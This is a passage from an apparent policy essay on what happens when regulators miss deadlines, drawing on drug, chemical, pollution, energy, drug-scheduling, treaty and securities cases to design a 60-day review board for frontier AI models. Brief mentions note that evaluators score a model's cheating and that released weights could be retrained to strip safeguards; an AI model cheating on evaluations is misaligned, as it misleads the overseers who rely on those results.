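The same paragraph lets governments make different arrangements "where justified by overriding reasons relating to the public interest", including the legitimate interests of third parties. A government that does not want silence to count as approval must therefore justify the exception. The general rule can benefit a hairdresser or an estate agent without having to apply to a dangerous activity. A state could easily argue that a catastrophic risk from an AI model was an overriding reason.

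### Sixty days for thalidomide

Congress put a review deadline in US drug law after a mass poisoning. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine made with the toxic solvent diethylene glycol. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the product for safety, and no law required it to.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to file an application with evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The application took effect on the sixtieth day, and the company could start selling, unless the government intervened first. Officials could postpone that date to as late as 180 days after filing, or refuse the application after giving the company a chance for a hearing. This was automatic clearance rather than deemed approval, because under the law the FDA's inaction did not count as an endorsement of the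 drug.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. The drug was already a popular sedative in Europe, and the application looked routine. The FDA gave it to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month before.

Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor. Before the 60 days ended, she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, so it could not take effect. The company sent more material, a new 60-day period began, and she found further gaps. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug for a long time. She asked Merrell about the nerve damage, and by May she also wanted evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company complained repeatedly to her and her superiors.

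In November 1961, reports from Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and its German maker took it off the market there. Merrell withdrew its US application the following March. Thalidomide harmed an estimated 10,000 or more babies worldwide.

If Kelsey had let the first deadline pass, Merrell could have begun selling the drug in November 1960, a year before those reports. Thalidomide is an odd example of automatic clearance failing, because she didn't let it pass. The clause worked as long as an official noticed the problem in time and was stubborn enough to keep acting on it, which was too much to depend on for every new drug.

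Kelsey also used much the same tactic as the San Francisco supervisors, who stopped the Stevenson Street homes by asking for more information. In both cases the applicant complained of endless questions. Kelsey's requests were legitimate because they concerned the drug's safety, but a statute that tried to prevent obstruction by banning repeated requests might have stopped her too.

The law also had a gap in that the 60-day rule covered sales but hardly applied to testing. Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and some babies in the United States were harmed even though the drug was never sold there.

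### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for years, mostly over prices, but his bill struggled until thalidomide became front-page news in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October. The law barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it, required them to show that the drug worked, and tightened controls on testing.

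Congress kept a deadline that gave the FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing. If the agency missed that date, the drug stayed off the market, and the company had to wait or sue. When the FDA later missed a similar deadline for generic drugs, Barr Laboratories sued, but the D.C. Circuit refused to move its applications forward.

Critics blamed the amendments for a "drug lag", in which patients in other countries got useful medicines years before Americans did. Such delays are serious because people can die waiting for a drug as well as from taking one. But it's hard to tell how much of the lag came from ending automatic clearance, because companies would have had to run large, long trials to prove their drugs worked even if Congress had kept the 60-day clause. Congress later tried to shorten the wait with new review deadlines, and a later section covers their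 effect on safety.

### Ninety days for a new chemical

Congress chose automatic clearance again for industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before it started making a new chemical. The agency could extend this period to 180 days for good cause. If the EPA took no action in that time, the company could go ahead.

The Act did not require the company to test the chemical first, and most notices contained little or no toxicity data. EPA scientists often had to estimate the danger from a chemical's structure and its similarity to better-known substances. The agency could restrict a chemical while it waited for more information, but only after concluding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it, which was harder when the company had supplied no data suggesting harm.

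EPA's silence was also hard to interpret. A chemical might have gone into production because EPA staff had looked at it closely and were satisfied, or because they knew too little to object. In both cases, the public saw no formal finding.

In June 2016 Congress amended the Act with support from both parties and much of the chemical industry. The EPA must now make a finding on every new chemical before production can start. It can find that the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, or that it is not likely to. If the agency lacks the information to judge, or thinks the chemical may present such a risk, it must issue an order that restricts the chemical or blocks it until the company provides more data. The EPA therefore has a clearer option when evidence is insufficient than the FDA had in choosing between approval and a hearing.

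The 90-day limit remained, with an unusual penalty for missing it. The EPA must then refund the company's fee and still make the finding. The company cannot begin production in the meantime.

The new requirement took effect the day the president signed it and covered chemicals already under review, but the EPA did not have the staff or procedures ready. By early 2017 about 600 chemicals were waiting, roughly double the usual number. That August the agency announced that it had cleared the backlog. The caseload had returned to normal, but reviews remained slow. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the EPA still usually missed the 90-day limit.

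Chemical companies complained that they could not plan a launch or promise customers a delivery date. Some said they would introduce new products abroad first. They also argued that delay could harm health, because customers would keep using older chemicals that might be worse and had never had to pass the same review. That last argument is a good one when the new chemical is safer, but the purpose of the review is to find that out. Companies often agreed to suspend the 90-day clock, because insisting on the deadline might only get them a restrictive decision.

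The refund did little to change this, because the fee was small next to the value of a delayed product and returning it left the agency with less money for reviewers.

### Why a mast is different from a medicine

People can see an antenna that a city allowed by mistake, and a court may be able to order its removal. But thousands of people may have taken a drug allowed by mistake before anyone connects it with an injury, and withdrawing the drug doesn't help them. A long-lived chemical can stay in water or in people's bodies after the factory stops making it. Both reversals fit the view that a regulator's silence is a bad basis for permission when the harm is hard to detect early and impossible to undo.

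The two reforms also show that requiring a decision does not ensure a timely one, since both agencies kept missing deadlines. The reforms did change who was harmed by the delay. Before them, a slow review exposed the public to an unexamined product, and afterwards it kept a product from people who might have benefited. Congress twice chose the second kind of mistake. In 2016, it might have greatly reduced the resulting delays by giving the EPA a few months to prepare and a bigger budget.

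The two cases are weaker evidence against approval by silence in general. Most permits subject to it concern small matters, such as a replacement antenna or a remodelled house, and even the harm from a badly planned block of flats is local and easy to see.

Drug law never gave up deemed approval completely. Before testing a new drug on people in the United States, a company must send the FDA its plans, and it can generally start 30 days later unless the agency puts the trial on hold. These trials can be dangerous, but they usually begin with a small number of volunteers under medical supervision, and the FDA can stop one that goes wrong.

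## What can a law do between automatic restriction and automatic clearance?

When a regulator misses its deadline, a law can provide for an outcome between banning the model and clearing it. The soft hammer of 1988 let companies keep burying waste, but only at sites that met stricter conditions. Other laws put a draft into effect, hand the decision to someone else, grant temporary permission, or impose a temporary ban, and some treaties count a country's silence as agreement. These designs suit different causes of delay, so one that would help a deadlocked board may do nothing for a board that can't measure the model.

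### The draft takes effect

In the *Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990*, Congress gave the FDA 12 months to propose new food labeling rules and 24 months to finish them. If the agency missed the second deadline, the proposed rules were to "be considered as the final regulations". The food industry would then have to follow rules the FDA had already written and published.

President George H. W. Bush signed the Act on 8 November 1990. The FDA published proposals in November 1991 and July 1992, held three public hearings and reviewed more than 40,000 comments. It had not issued final rules by 8 November 1992, so the proposals became final that day.

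A dispute inside the government caused much of the last delay. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Boosts Nutrition Data on Food Labels* (1992) reports that the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, and the agriculture secretary, Edward Madigan, argued for nearly a month. Sullivan wanted labels to compare a food's nutrients with a 2,000-calorie daily diet, while industry wanted a higher number. Bush met both men for more than an hour and mostly sided with Sullivan. The government announced the rules on 2 December.

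On 6 January 1993 the FDA revoked the drafts, which had been law for 59 days, and published its final rules in their place. FDA's *Food Labeling Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990* (1993) says that public comments had revealed problems with the drafts and that keeping them might have forced companies to relabel their products twice. The agency skipped the usual round of comments on the revocation, partly because nobody had had time to do much based on the drafts.

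Magill (1995) found in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* that the clause pushed the FDA to settle key issues and considerably strengthened the agency's position with both the companies it regulated and the rest of the executive branch. This was probably because opponents could no longer keep the old labels by stalling.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Magill also found that the clause put food labels at or near the top of the FDA's agenda and that the agency "substantially" met the deadline. "Substantially" is generous, since the FDA was two months late, but the agency habitually missed deadlines and this was a very large job. To work that quickly, it neglected other duties, passed decisions down to more junior staff, and arguably left too little time for some scientific questions.

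Congress used the same device for dietary supplements, with a deadline of 31 December 1993. The Tan Sheet reported that an FDA official told a conference two weeks beforehand that the agency "fully intends" to publish on time. The final rules appeared in the Federal Register on 4 January 1994 (FDA, 1994).

The main weakness of this design is that a draft may not be good enough to serve as law. The FDA had one year to propose what became 21 regulations. Partly because time was short, its economists prepared a single analysis of the costs and benefits of all the label changes, according to the Mercatus Center's *Retrospective Analysis of the Regulations Implementing the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act*. An agency that preferred its own draft could also miss the deadline on purpose to avoid answering the public's objections. The FDA answered the objections and replaced its drafts, but the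 Act did not require it to replace them.

The FDA could replace one set of rules with another without much harm because companies did not yet have to comply with either. But a draft finding about an AI model might take effect immediately, and the developer could lose customers before the board corrected a mistake.

In the 60-day example, the board's staff could publish a proposed finding on day 30 that would take effect on day 61 if the board had not voted. This would resolve a two-two split by making the staff's finding legally binding.

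### Someone else decides

In 1990 Congress also told the EPA to set national limits on toxic air pollution from many kinds of industrial plant, in stages over ten years. The limits are known as MACT standards, for "maximum achievable control technology". If the EPA missed a date, Section 112(j) of the Clean Air Act passed the job of setting limits to permitting authorities, mostly state agencies.

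EPA's *Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1994) set out the procedure. If the EPA missed its deadline for issuing a standard, each large plant of the kind the standard would cover had to apply for a permit 18 months later. The permitting authority then had to set a limit for that plant equivalent to the one it thought the EPA would have chosen. The plant had up to three years to comply. An EPA fact sheet (2003) explained that once the EPA issued the national standard, the plant would eventually have to revise its permit to match.

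The clause gave the EPA an 18-month grace period and then replaced one national decision with many local ones, but the EPA repeatedly postponed the handover.

In April 1999, EPA tried to extend one group's application deadline to 15 December. EPA's *Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1999) records that the agency withdrew the extension on 14 May after an objection and issued another the same day. Without an extension, the applications would have been due on 15 May, 18 months after EPA missed its deadline for issuing the standards.

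The last group of standards was due on 15 November 2000, so applications were due on 15 May 2002. On 5 April 2002, the EPA split the application into two parts. WilmerHale's *MACT Hammer Update*, a law firm's note to clients, explains that plants had to send only a simple notice in 2002 and could wait two more years to supply the details a state would need to set a limit.

The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the Act did not allow the extra two years. Industry groups asked the court to dismiss the case because the club had not raised this point during the EPA's comment period. The club and the EPA then agreed to cut the two years to one. EPA (2003) later replaced that single date with several, based on its agreed timetable for finishing the overdue standards.

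| Source of the deadline | When plants had to submit full details |
|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, as the Sierra Club read it | 15 May 2002 |
| EPA rule of April 2002 | 15 May 2004 |
| Proposed settlement of August 2002 | 15 May 2003 |
| EPA rule of May 2003 | Different dates for different groups of plants |

The law firm Honigman told clients that one group, which included combustion turbines and iron and steel foundries, had until 30 October 2003 to submit the second part. The firm expected the EPA to finish every standard before the new dates, so that no plant would have to submit it.

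The EPA had the same aim. When it announced the settlement, it said the remaining time should prevent case-by-case decisions "for all or virtually all affected source categories". It had a sensible reason, since states and companies would otherwise have spent money on individual limits that a national standard might soon replace. But this also meant that the agency controlled when its own missed deadlines would have consequences.

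The threat still seems to have helped. When the EPA proposed the staggered dates, it said it wanted to create new incentives to finish the standards promptly. Its administrator signed 13 of them on 28 February 2003, more than two years late but 16 days before the 16 March cut-off. If the EPA had missed that cut-off, plants covered by those standards would have had to send in complete applications by 15 May, according to the West Virginia Department of Environmental Protection's *112(j) MACT Hammer Part 2 Applications May No Longer Be Due* (2003).

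A different problem arose when courts cancelled standards that the EPA had already issued. The North Carolina Division of Air Quality's *112(j) Permitting Program* mentions an April 2009 memo on whether section 112(j) applied in such cases, including that of industrial boilers. After a 2008 court ruling on power plants, Morales expected doubts about whether the section applied to frustrate any interim limits on existing plants. Coal-fired plants alone supplied more than half of US electricity and emitted over 150,000 tons of hazardous air pollutants a year. An AI law would need to specify whether a finding cancelled by a court is treated as if the regulator had never made it.

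The law would also need a substitute capable of doing the work. State agencies already issued permits to factories and could study the controls that similar plants used, but few organisations have the staff and access to test an unreleased AI model. The substitute could also be late.

If the board missed its 60-day deadline, the case could pass to a named official, who would have 20 more days to apply the same test. This would break a tie but would not make a disputed measurement clearer.

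### Go ahead now, pay back later

Electricity regulation allows some disputed changes to take effect while the regulator is still deciding. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility that wants to raise a rate for wholesale power or interstate transmission must normally give the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission 60 days' notice. The commission can accept the new rate, reject it, or suspend it for up to five months and hold a hearing.

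If the hearing is still going when the suspension ends, the utility may start charging the new rate. The commission can require it to keep records of who paid what and to refund, with interest, any part of the increase that is found unjustified. The utility has to prove that the increase is reasonable.

Suppose a utility files on 1 January for an increase of $10 per megawatt-hour. Without a suspension, the new rate would take effect on 2 March. The commission suspends it for the full five months, so the utility starts charging the extra $10 on 2 August. The following spring, the commission decides that only $6 was justified. The utility must return $4 for every megawatt-hour it has sold at the higher rate, plus interest.

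Since the early 1980s, the commission has generally suspended a rate increase for the maximum five months when more than a tenth of the increase appears excessive. In other cases it may suspend the increase for a single day, which still protects customers by making the increase refundable.

The refund makes delay more tolerable, which can also prolong it. The Federal Power Commission, which the present commission replaced in 1977, used a very similar procedure for natural gas. In 1960 a report to President-elect Kennedy cited the old commission's estimate that its existing staff would need 13 years to clear the gas producers' pending rate cases. Meanwhile, customers paid the disputed rates. A refund could return their money years later, but it couldn't restore the business a factory had lost because its energy cost too much.

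Refunds work because a utility knows who its customers are and how much each one paid, and because any dollar can replace another. Provisional permission can't be undone this way once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can download and copy the files, and no one has a complete list of the people who hold them. If the regulator ruled against the model five months later, the developer could delete its own copy and pay a large fine, but other people could keep running theirs and could retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

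A developer can more easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. But withdrawal stops only future use. Someone who had already used the model to find a weakness in a bank's software would still know about it.

When the threshold concerns automating AI research, provisional internal use may be the hardest kind to undo. In five months, the model could help its developer design and train a successor. The board might order the developer to delete the successor, but the developer's researchers would still remember the methods that had worked.

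On day 61, the board's statute could let the developer offer the model through its own servers, provided it kept full records and had a tested way to shut the model down. Until the board ruled, the statute would still forbid the developer to publish the weights or use the model for AI research.

### A ban that runs out

The Controlled Substances Act allows the government to do the opposite, restricting a drug first and studying it properly later. Permanently banning a new drug can take a long time, because officials must consider eight factors and get a scientific and medical evaluation from the health department. In 1984 Congress gave the attorney general the power to restrict new street drugs temporarily through a faster process. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) uses this power on the attorney general's behalf.

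The DEA must first find that a temporary listing is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". It considers three of the eight factors: how people are abusing the drug, how widespread the abuse is, and the risk to public health. It must also notify the health department and publish its plan at least 30 days before the order. The drug then goes into Schedule I, the most restrictive category. The order lasts two years, and the DEA can extend it by one year if it has started the process for a permanent listing.

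The 30-day notice period can change the result. In August 2016 the DEA announced that it would temporarily list the main active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people take for pain or to get off opioids. Users protested, members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan in October.

A temporary restriction can be extended repeatedly, as happened with fentanyl. Drug makers were avoiding bans by making small changes to the fentanyl molecule, so in February 2018 the DEA temporarily listed a whole class of related substances. The order was due to expire on 6 February 2020, and the government had not made the listing permanent. That day, President Trump signed an extension passed by Congress. Congress extended the listing several more times before making it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the first order.

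The expiry date changes the effect of inaction. At first, nothing is restricted until the DEA acts. Once the order is in force, the restriction lapses on the expiry date unless the DEA acts again or Congress does, so inaction then leads to clearance. The same would be true of the FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day emergency orders.

Congress kept extending the fentanyl listing because fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, and politicians did not want to be responsible for letting the ban end. A restriction on a little-known AI model might not get the same attention. It could expire during a government shutdown or because a board's vote to renew it was tied.

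An end date still makes sense because the DEA can impose a temporary listing on less evidence than a permanent one, and it would be unfair to ban a drug forever on that evidence. But Schedule I also makes lawful research on a drug harder, which can slow the work needed to decide whether the ban should continue. A temporary restriction on an AI model should therefore leave the board and outside testers free to examine the model.

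The drug law also depends on an official being willing to make the first decision. A board that missed day 60 would not have made one, so the AI statute would have to start the temporary restriction automatically or let one person, such as the chair, impose it.

A statute could restrict the model from day 61 to day 150, then allow the developer to release it on day 151 if the board still had not voted.

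### When countries say nothing

An international threshold would face another kind of delay, because dozens of governments might have to approve every change. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, had this problem with its main safety treaty. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the member countries had formally accepted it. The IMO adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none received enough acceptances to take effect.

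The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea reversed the default for amending most of its technical rules by counting silence as acceptance, a procedure called tacit acceptance. Two-thirds of the member countries present and voting must first adopt an amendment. Governments then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment is accepted unless more than a third of the members object, or the objecting members' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. It takes effect six months after acceptance for every member that has not objected.

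The change made the process much more predictable. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, governments used the new process to adopt security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004. Eighteen months is quick for a treaty but far too slow for a decision about a single AI model, because a company may release several new models in that time.

Tacit acceptance also helps only after countries have adopted a measure. In October 2025, IMO members were due to vote on a plan to charge ships for some of their greenhouse-gas emissions, under a pollution treaty that also uses tacit acceptance. The United States opposed the plan, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Because the plan was not adopted, its opponents did not have to collect objections later.

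A country that objects to a safety amendment is generally not bound by it, which is a serious gap if companies train the most capable models there. A treaty could follow the tonnage rule and weight objections by each country's share of AI computing power. That would make it harder to pass a rule that the countries with the most computing power intended to ignore, but it might also let one or two of them block any change. A government's silence is also weak evidence of commitment, since it may have simply neglected to object and may not have inspectors who can enforce the new rule.

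If a treaty set the capability line that the 60-day board applied, member countries could vote to lower the line, and the change would bind every member that had not objected by a set date. But the board would still have to decide whether a particular model had crossed it.

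## How do regulators and applicants behave when the clock has consequences?

When missing a deadline has consequences, a regulator may rush its decision or look for a reason to restart the clock, and an applicant may time its filing around the deadline. Politicians who control an agency's budget and appointments can cause it to miss a deadline without intervening in the case. The best-measured example is drug approval, where researchers have debated since 2008 whether the FDA approves less safe drugs when a deadline is close.

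### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1991 the FDA took 33 months on average to review a new drug. The next year Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies paid fees to fund more FDA reviewers, and in return the FDA tried to decide most applications by a target date. The target for a standard drug was 12 months, cut to ten after 1997. The target was six months for a priority drug, one that fills a gap in treatment or clearly improves on existing medicines. The average review in 2001 took 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

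The FDA's deadlines for reviewing drugs were performance goals that no law required it to meet, and if it missed one, the drug stayed unapproved. But the agency had promised to meet the deadline for nine in ten applications, and it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it fell short.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the FDA's drug-review deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs that it approved at any other time, and counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the FDA's strongest label warning. This happened to 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline and 3% of the rest.

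The FDA replied that the data contained mistakes, and Carpenter acknowledged some of them. In a 151-page memo posted online, he admitted that his team had left out "four or five" black-box warnings, but wrote that the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports his corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

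The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Five more warnings among the 226 would raise their rate to 7%, which is why both sides cared so much about a few entries.

### What the follow-up added

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first checked whether the targets had changed the timing of FDA drug approvals. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. Under the six-month target, a priority drug's chance of approval in month six was eight times its chance in month four. By month eight, it had dropped to about a twelfth of the peak. Before the targets existed, the chance of approval had been lower in month six than in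 month four or month eight.

Standard drugs showed a similar pattern. Approvals bunched in month 12 when the target was 12 months and in month 10 when the target became 10 months, although the drop after month 10 was less clear. That shift is hard to explain except by the deadline.

The safety analysis covered 337 drugs. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These drugs also had more safety alerts. Companies were somewhat more likely to discontinue a version of them, but that difference could have been chance. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain because so few drugs are withdrawn, and its standard error implies a 95% range from about 1.5 to 32.

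In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had written the agency's 2008 letter to the journal, say the follow-up still contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. When they cleaned the data and accounted for those explanations, the link between time pressure and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

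The critics dispute only the safety result, so the finding that approvals bunch still stands. The link to safety is plausible but unsettled. One reason for doubt is that reviewers probably need until the last week to assess a drug with worrying data, so the drug's risk may explain its late approval rather than result from a rushed review. Carpenter and his co-authors tried to address this by comparing otherwise similar drugs, but they could match only on what they had measured.

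Some support comes from a setting with no legal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in the working paper *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals also surge in December and at the end of each month, and that the drugs approved then cause more adverse effects. If this holds up, reviewers' own desire to finish pending work can cause some of the same harm as a legal deadline.

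Deadline pressure most likely affects the end of a review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time at that stage. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA reviewed under its target deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. It is less certain whether last-minute approvals skipped the committee more often than other approvals under the same deadlines, because the result held in only one of their two models.

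They also give a reason why a sensible official might accept the risk. Everyone can see at once that a decision is late, and the budget may suffer within a year. A bad approval takes much longer to come to light, and nobody may ever connect it with the deadline.

The drug deadlines got some useful medicines to patients sooner, so none of this makes them a mistake overall. But it suggests that an AI board with a 60-day limit would probably issue most of its findings in the last few days and have less time for the work that normally comes last, such as an outside check on how the staff scored a model's cheating. The pressure would be stronger than at the FDA, which could miss its target and still have the power to decide before the drug went on sale.

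A drug's chance of approval dropped steeply after month six, once the FDA had missed its deadline and a decision could no longer improve the agency's on-time record. A board that missed its deadline would have the same reason to turn to cases it could still finish on time, and the default outcome might then last far longer than the drafters had imagined.

### Stopping the clock without deciding

Instead of rushing a decision to meet a deadline, an official can declare the file incomplete, pause the clock until some document arrives, or refuse the application and invite the applicant to try again. Each of these avoids the default and can be proper, as Frances Kelsey's requests for more evidence on thalidomide were.

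Refusal is the easiest response to a deadline to overlook. Carpenter and colleagues left rejected drugs out of their study, partly because a rejection before the deadline often just sends the work back to the company and does little harm to the FDA's reputation. That rejection still counts as an on-time decision. Such rejections may help explain why reviews still averaged 19 months in 2001 despite targets of a year or less.

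An AI statute that cleared a model automatically on day 61 would encourage the same habit. A board with three incompatible measurements and four days left could find, on weak evidence, that the model had crossed the threshold, and tell the developer to notify again with better logs. The model would not be cleared by default, but the developer would be under a restriction because the board had run short of time.

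Drafters can ban some of these moves, as California did when it stopped cities from adding new items to their lists. Moves that both the regulator and the applicant want are harder to ban.

### The yearly letters about the Klamath dams

Under Section 401 of the Clean Water Act, a company that wants a federal licence for a project that may discharge into a river, such as a hydroelectric dam, must first ask the state to certify that the project meets water-quality requirements. If the state "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable time, and in any case within one year, the law waives the requirement. The state then loses its power under this section to stop the dam or attach conditions, and the federal agency alone decides whether to issue the licence.

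States and applicants avoided the one-year deadline by restarting it. Shortly before the year ended, the applicant withdrew its request and refiled it, and the state treated the refiled request as new, with another year to decide. Applicants had good reason to cooperate if the state would otherwise refuse the request.

The D.C. Circuit considered the practice in a case about a series of old dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. PacifiCorp, a power company, ran them under a 1954 licence that expired in 2006. The dams did not meet modern environmental standards, and modernising them was presumably not worth the money, so the company proposed to keep the upper dams and retire the lower ones. It asked both states for certification in 2006. While the states considered the request, PacifiCorp kept the dams running on one-year licences from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission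 (FERC).

In 2010 PacifiCorp, both states, several tribes, farmers, fishermen and conservation groups signed a settlement that aimed to retire the dams by 2020. Under the settlement, the states were to suspend their reviews, and PacifiCorp was to withdraw and refile its requests "as necessary to avoid the certifications being deemed waived". Each year the company withdrew its request and resubmitted the same one in a single one-page letter.

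The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, had not signed the agreement. In May 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had lost their power over the project. FERC called the delay regrettable but refused in 2014, reasoning that each letter was a separate request with its own one-year deadline. The tribe went to court that December, and the judges put the case on hold while the signatories tried a revised plan. The judges resumed the case in May 2018 because the dams had still not been removed.

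In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Fed. Energy Regulatory Comm'n*, Judge Sentelle (2019) ruled for the tribe, holding that the states had waived their authority. He wrote that the letters "were not new requests at all", and that the states' "deliberate and contractual idleness" was exactly the kind of failure to act that the law was meant to cover. The states could not claim that they lacked information, because PacifiCorp's file had been complete for more than ten years. He also noted that the problem had become common, with 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC waiting for a state, four of them for over a decade.

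FERC had warned that such a ruling might achieve nothing. If the states had waived certification, it said, it would have to deny the licence, and PacifiCorp would then need to file a plan for removing the dams, which would also require state certification. Sentelle answered that practical worries could not override the statute, and that removal might have been well under way if FERC had found a waiver when the year first ran out. The ruling would at least give the tribe and FERC a place in the negotiations.

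California Trout, a conservation group, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. FERC opposed the request, and the justices declined to take the case. FERC approved the removal of the four lower dams in 2022, and crews finished the work in 2024.

It would be unfair to call the whole arrangement a dodge, since the settlement required PacifiCorp to pay for interim environmental measures and its original timetable failed mainly because federal money never came. Many of the signatories wanted the dams gone as much as anyone. But everybody who could have objected to the yearly letter had agreed to it, and the tribe that lived with the dams had no say. A deadline meant to protect an applicant from delay does little for outsiders when the applicant is happy to wait.

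An AI developer might be happy to wait too. If it could use the model internally during the review, sending a new letter every 59 days would suit it and spare the board a difficult vote. A statute could prevent this by counting all requests about the same model as one, or by requiring the board to publish every extension with its reasons. The statute would also have to define how much retraining makes a model new. The D.C. Circuit declined to decide the equivalent question for dams, which is how different a request must be to restart the one-year clock.

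The ruling also left states another way to avoid the deadline. The Second Circuit had suggested in 2018 that a state short of time could deny a request "without prejudice", meaning that the applicant may apply again. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case brought by two Californian irrigation districts, that such a denial counts as acting on the request. A state that once accepted a letter every year can therefore issue a refusal every year instead. That is an improvement for outsiders, since a refusal is public and the applicant can challenge it, but the project may wait just as long.

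### What applicants can do with a date

When the applicant's notice starts the clock, the applicant can choose when the deadline falls. A developer that notified the hypothetical board on 1 November would put day 60 on 31 December, when half the staff might be away. If Congress had not agreed a budget, the developer could also give notice a few weeks before a likely shutdown.

Officials have long timed their decisions strategically. Gersen and O'Connell (2009), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe how the workplace-safety agency cancelled planned tuberculosis rules for hospitals, prisons and homeless shelters on 31 December 2003, and no major newspaper reported it. They doubt that such timing hides much, because federal agencies publish almost everything and plenty of people are watching. They think it makes monitoring and responding harder, which can determine who takes part. For example,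 a trade association can keep a lawyer on call over Christmas more easily than a small charity can.

The harm matters more when a regulator's failure to decide has legal force. If the board missed its 31 December deadline and the law automatically cleared the model, a group that returned to work on 5 January could object only after the clearance.

Applicants can also choose how much to file at once. Under rules the FCC adopted in 2018, a company can put many small wireless antennas into one application, and a city generally gets no more time to review the batch than it would for one antenna. This saves both sides paperwork when the antennas are nearly identical, but it is much less reasonable for cases that need separate study.

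Suppose the board has enough testers for two proper reviews every 60 days, and a developer gives notice of six models on the same day. The board needs 180 days to review them all. Under automatic clearance, four models would pass on day 61 without a proper review, and the developer would hope that the board had reviewed the harmless ones first. Under automatic restriction, giving notice of all six at once would block the developer's own products, so it would probably submit the most valuable model first and hold back the rest. It might still submit all six if a smaller rival was about to give notice, because the rival's model would then have to wait behind them.

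If a missed deadline cleared a system automatically, a developer that expected an adverse finding would gain from delivering its test logs late, or in a form that took weeks to read. Pausing the clock until the logs are usable, not just until they arrive, removes most of that advantage. But it also gives the board a reason to call usable logs unusable, to gain time. A neutral person who could settle such disputes in two or three days would help, but would have to be available even on 31 December.

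### Silence that comes from outside

Someone other than the regulator or the applicant can also cause delay by stopping the agency from working, most simply by withholding money. Carpenter and colleagues point out that cutting a slow agency's budget can make it even slower, so a politician can prolong a delay while presenting the cut as a punishment for it. Congress's failure to fund the Yucca Mountain review had much the same effect.

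Vacancies can also keep an agency from deciding. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees over dismissals and other penalties, lacked enough members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Undecided cases had no automatic outcome, and about 3,800 were waiting by the end.

FERC lost its quorum in February 2017, when a resignation left only two of its five commissioners in office. It needed three to act. Without a quorum it could not suspend electricity rate increases, so every one would have taken effect after the usual 60 days. On the last day with three members, the commissioners gave their staff the power to suspend increases or make them refundable. The staff used that power for about six months, until new members arrived. FERC could do this because it saw the vacancy coming and the law offered an option between approving and rejecting an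 increase. A board that could only choose between "crossed" and "not crossed" would have had little to delegate except the decision itself.

Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, a company that wants to sell shares to the public files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the statement takes effect automatically 20 days later. Companies normally avoid this by adding a standard sentence, called a delaying amendment, that postpones the effective date until the SEC allows them to proceed. They would rather have SEC staff find a mistake than have investors sue over it, and they want to set the share price at the last moment.

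The federal government was shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The SEC sent most of its staff home and could not declare ordinary registrations effective. Companies could still leave out the delaying amendment so that their registrations took effect automatically after 20 days. On 9 October the SEC's staff made this easier by saying that they would not object if the filing omitted the final price. MapLight Therapeutics, a drug developer, and Navan, which sells business-travel software, both went public this way later that month. Funds holding the cryptocurrencies Litecoin and HBAR used the same route and began trading on 28 October.

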